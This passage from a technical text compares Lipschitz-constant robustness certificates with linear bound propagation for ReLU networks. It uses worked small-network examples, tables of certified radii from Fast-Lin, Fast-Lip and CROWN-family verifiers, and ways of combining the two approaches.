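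## Lipschitz certificates compared with linear bound propagation

A Lipschitz certificate bounds a score difference indirectly, by bounding how fast it can change, while linear bound propagation bounds the difference directly. Earlier sections used linear bound propagation to find the ranges of neuron inputs and to bound Jacobians, but it can also certify robustness on its own.

### How linear bounds pass through a network

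Only undecided ReLUs need an approximation. If the input z of such a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u over the ball, the method encloses its output between two lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the range:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues introduced together with Fast-Lip, sets α to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose and refine the lines. According to *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof language Lean, α-CROWN optimizes parameters such as α, and β-CROWN adds the constraints that arise when branch and bound splits a neuron.

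To get a lower bound on a score difference, the algorithm works backward, as Shi and colleagues describe.

1. Write the difference as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Substitute the previous layer's formula for each z, and repeat until only the input x remains.
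4. The result has the form a · x + c. Its minimum over the ball of radius r around x₀ is a · x₀ + c − r‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the dual norm.

The ranges l and u come from first running the same procedure on each earlier layer. The last step takes the dual norm of one known vector, whereas a Lipschitz certificate uses the dual norm of the worst gradient in the region.

### The small network at x = 3

For radii up to 2, both ReLUs are on throughout the ball, so the lower bound on g is exactly 4 − r. For radii between 2 and 3, the first ReLU is still always on and the second is undecided. The second enters g with a minus sign, so only its upper line matters. At r = 2.5 its input runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the line is 0.9(z + 0.5), and with z = x − 1 we get

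g(x) ≥ 2x − 0.9(x − 0.5) = 1.1x + 0.45.

The smallest value of this line on the ball is 1, at x = 0.5. For any radius r between 2 and 3, the minimum is at x = 3 − r, where the upper line is zero, so the lower bound on g is 6 − 2r. This bound is positive for every radius below the true robust radius of 3.

| Method | Certified radius at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 1.26 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 1.33 |
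| Interval bounds on the two scores | 1.33 |
| LipSDP | 2 |
| Exact global constant | 2 |
| Exact local constant, best single ball | 2 |
| Exact local constants on nested balls | 3 |
| Linear bound propagation | 3 |

In the interval row, A ≥ 6 − 2r and B ≤ 2 + r, so g ≥ 4 − 3r. This bound pairs the lowest A with the highest B, although they occur at opposite ends of the ball. Linear bounds rule out this pairing because they are still functions of x when the algorithm subtracts one score from the other.

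### What each method leaves out

A Lipschitz bound uses the same constant in every direction. With K = 2, the lower bound on g is 4 − 2|x − 3|, which falls equally fast on both sides of 3, although g falls only to the left. Suppose the input can only increase, from 3 to at most 10. Both ReLUs are then always on, and linear propagation gives a lower bound of 4 on g. Even the exact local Lipschitz constant on this interval, which is 1, gives a lower bound of only 4 − 7 = −3.

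Sharifi and Fazlyab also make this point, noting that for differentiable networks a Lipschitz bound uses only the norm of the gradient. A global bound computed from the weights also does not depend on the input or the biases, but it holds for every input and every radius.

The line 1.1x + 0.45 has a direction and an offset, but it is valid only between 0.5 and 5.5. Another input or a larger ball requires new lines, and finding the largest certifiable radius takes a binary search. At the centre, the line gives 3.75 while g is 4, whereas a Lipschitz bound is always exact there.

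On a ball so small that no neuron can switch between active and inactive, the network is linear, and linear bound propagation gives the same certificate as an exact local Lipschitz constant. As the ball grows, linear bound propagation loses accuracy at each neuron that can now switch. When the input has many dimensions, this loss depends strongly on the norm.

Consider a score difference with 100 inputs,

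s(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀))/10,

at x = 0, where the margin is 1. The hidden weights form the identity matrix and the output weights have length 1, so the product bound is 1 and certifies a Euclidean radius of 1. This is exact, because raising every input by 0.1 is a change of length 1 that brings s to zero.

Linear propagation does much worse here. In a ball of radius r, each xᵢ can range from −r to r, so each upper line is (xᵢ + r)/2. Summing the 100 lines and dividing by 10 gives (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/20 + 5r. The first term is at most r/2, so the bound on the total loss is 5.5r and the certified radius is 0.18. The bound is loose because the offsets are computed as if every xᵢ could reach r at the same time, which is impossible in a Euclidean ball.

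In the maximum norm, every input can change by r at once, so linear propagation certifies the true radius of 0.1. Converting the Euclidean constant gives the same radius here, but it can give one that is far too small when a few inputs dominate the gradient (see the section on changing norms).

### Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip in 2018

Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip use the same ranges for the neuron inputs, so comparing their results isolates the effect of bounding the output's slope instead of the output itself. Weng and colleagues ran both on ordinary digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer and on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048. The table gives average radii over 100 images with random target classes. The attack column gives the average distance to an adversarial example, which is an upper limit on the average true radius.

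| Network | Norm | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | Maximum | 0.0026 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Digits, 2 layers | Euclidean | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.88 |
| Digits, 2 layers | 1-norm | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 17.3 |
| Digits, 4 layers | Maximum | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |
| Digits, 4 layers | Euclidean | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
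| Digits, 4 layers | 1-norm | 0.0018 | 0.728 | 1.58 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | Maximum | below 0.00001 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | Euclidean | 0.011 | 0.0033 | 0.041 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 1-norm | below 0.00001 | 0.082 | 0.722 | 17.2 |

Fast-Lin certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lip in almost every case, and the gap grows with network depth. In the maximum norm, Fast-Lin's radius is 1.2 times as large as Fast-Lip's on the 2-layer digit network and about 13 times as large on the 6-layer CIFAR-10 network.

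The exception is the 1-norm on the 2-layer network. For this norm, the Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest entry of the gradient, so Fast-Lip can bound each entry separately without loosening the result. Bounding them separately gives a looser result in the other norms, which combine the entries into a length or a sum. The network also has only one hidden layer, so the intervals can't loosen further in later layers.

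The Euclidean rows are more favorable to Lipschitz bounds than the 2018 paper's conclusion that operator-norm bounds are much worse. On the 4-layer digit network, the product bound is much better than Fast-Lip's and only 6 percent worse than Fast-Lin's.

It also looks worse in the maximum norm than it has to, because its figures in the table multiply the layers' maximum norms, which add up absolute values. Dividing the Euclidean radius by √784 = 28 instead gives the 4-layer network a maximum-norm radius of 0.0063, more than twice Fast-Lip's and about three quarters of Fast-Lin's.

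Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip took 0.13 to 0.23 seconds per image on the 2-layer network, except that Fast-Lip needed 1.4 seconds for the 1-norm. On the 6-layer network, Fast-Lin took 37 to 61 seconds and Fast-Lip took 88 to 119, on one processor core. A baseline based on linear programming gave radii on the 2-layer network that were 10 percent larger than Fast-Lin's in the maximum norm and 19 percent larger in the Euclidean norm, but it took 133 and 1,523 times as long, respectively.

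Both methods also certified radii well below the true ones. For a 3-layer classifier with 20 neurons per layer, an exact solver found an average radius of 0.068 in the maximum norm, while Fast-Lin certified 0.023 and Fast-Lip 0.014. Some shortfall is unavoidable in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, whether it bounds slopes or outputs, can guarantee a 1-norm radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons.

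### Euclidean comparisons since 2025

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared verifiers in the Euclidean norm, on digit and CIFAR-10 networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. α-CROWN certified few inputs. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which are more elaborate methods built on the same linear bounds, certified many more, but on most of the networks they still certified far fewer than either the product bound or LipSDP. The product bound is the simplest Lipschitz certificate, though both the norm and the choice of networks favored it.

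SDP-CROWN, the method the paper proposes, did better still. It keeps linear bounds but chooses their offsets for a whole layer at once, using the fact that a single Euclidean norm bound applies to all the inputs together.

In the 100-input example, ReLU(xᵢ) = (xᵢ + |xᵢ|)/2 and the sum of the |xᵢ| is at most 10r in the ball, so the combined offset falls from 5r to r/2. This lowers the bound on the total loss from 5.5r to r and raises the certified radius from 0.18 to the true value of 1. In the experiments, SDP-CROWN was consistently tighter than both Lipschitz methods and came close to the upper limit set by attacks in most cases. The comparison is slightly unfair to LipSDP, which had to split some networks into groups of one or two layers and multiply the results.

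The ranking depends on how the networks were trained. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends SDP-CROWN and tests the new method on the same Lipschitz-regularized networks and on unregularized ones. The unregularized networks are harder for Lipschitz methods, and the original SDP-CROWN also becomes too conservative on them. On the regularized networks, the new method often certified more inputs than BICCOS and β-CROWN in less time.

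Training can favour output bounds just as strongly. Kolter and Wong's digit classifier had far larger certified radii in the maximum norm than Tsuzuku's Lipschitz-trained network, partly because its training made a relaxation of its outputs tight. Weng and colleagues note that Kolter and Wong's procedure for bounding the layers is the same as Fast-Lin's for a particular choice of parameters, although the two groups derived it differently. Results on a network trained for one certificate are weak evidence of how good the other is in general.

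Verifiers based on output bounds have a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the sixth edition's results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Wooding (2026) announced the seventh, for July 2026, in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

### One input or millions

For a network with a known global Lipschitz constant, a certificate requires only a single forward pass, as Brau and colleagues emphasize. That pass gives the margin, and only a division remains. Verification has to analyse the network again for each input, and the computation needed grows with the number of neurons. Brau and colleagues consider even the relaxed verification methods too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

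The verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues gives a sense of the trade. For its 8 milliseconds per output, they cite median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for alternatives on comparable networks. Against the slowest alternative, the 17 minutes it spends on the digit classifier's norms pay off after about 140 inputs. Against the fastest, it takes about half a million. (Murray's floating-point version cuts the preparation so much that this calculation hardly matters any more.)

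The two approaches also differ in what a user has to trust. Once the Lipschitz constant has been proved, checking each certificate takes a few comparisons, whereas checking a linear bound involves the whole network every time. *TorchLean* lets Lean either compute the linear bounds itself, for small demonstration networks, or check a certificate from an external verifier.

### Is a local Lipschitz bound just a weaker output bound?

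For one input and one radius, knowing the exact output range is always at least as useful as knowing the exact local Lipschitz constant, and often more useful. If K is the exact constant on a ball of radius r, the Lipschitz argument proves that the score difference is at least gap − Kr throughout the ball, so the exact minimum can't be lower than that. At x = 3 with r = 2.5, the exact minimum of g is 1, while the exact constant gives a lower bound of only 4 − 5 = −1.

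But nobody can compute exact minima for large networks, and the argument doesn't hold for the bounds people can compute. The 100-input example is a counterexample, because its product bound beats linear propagation by a factor of 5.5 even though it is at least as loose as any local constant one could use. The 1-norm results on the 2-layer digit network are a second counterexample, and that network is trained.

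Part of the apparent weakness also comes from using a single ball. Zhang and colleagues prove that the integral over nested balls, which recovered the full radius of 3 in the small network, never gives a worse bound than a single ball. In practice they approximate the integral from above with 30 intervals.

With this refinement, their RecurJac algorithm certified average radii of 0.029 and 0.024 in the maximum norm on ordinary 3-layer and 4-layer digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, for random target classes. In the 2018 paper, Fast-Lin's radii on networks of the same sizes were 0.022 and 0.008. On adversarially trained networks, Fast-Lin's radii were larger, at 0.173 and 0.112, compared with 0.138 and 0.086 for RecurJac.

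These figures come from two papers whose results for Fast-Lip differ by up to a factor of about 18, so their set-ups must have differed and the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Comparing the best current version of each method on the same network weights would be more informative.

A Lipschitz bound can also certify inputs that an output bound doesn't cover. An output bound for a ball of radius 2.5 around x = 3 gives no certificate for x = 10. The global Lipschitz constant of 2 certifies a radius of 5.5 around x = 10, where the margin is 11.

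### Using both

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to run the Lipschitz certificate first, since it takes less computation, and keep the larger radius when both are run. Both methods are sound in exact arithmetic, so a user can certify most inputs with a global Lipschitz constant and run linear bound propagation only on the rest.

The methods can also improve each other inside the network. RecurJac takes its neuron ranges from linear bound propagation. A Lipschitz bound on a neuron's input can also tighten those ranges. It gives a range around the input's value at the centre of the input region, and the true range lies in the overlap between this range and the one from linear bound propagation.

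Let v be the sum (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀))/10 from the earlier example, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(2 − v). On the Euclidean ball of radius 1, linear propagation proves only that v is at most 5.5, which does not establish whether this neuron is on or off. The Lipschitz bound proves that v is at most 1, so the neuron is always on and linear propagation can pass through it without loss.

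Branch and bound works with either kind of bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab split the input set into smaller pieces and bound the network on each. Splitting improves even the certificate from the global constant. For the small network, that constant certifies a radius of 2 at x = 3. We can raise the radius to 2.5 by splitting the interval from 0.5 to 5.5 in half. The midpoints of the halves are 1.75 and 4.25, where g is 2.75 and 5.25. Every point is within 1.25 of the midpoint of its half, so g can fall by at most 2.5 from its value there and stays positive on both halves.

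Splitting the input works well for controllers with only a few inputs. Halving every side of a box with d inputs creates 2ᵈ pieces, which is too many to check for an image, so β-CROWN splits undecided neurons instead.
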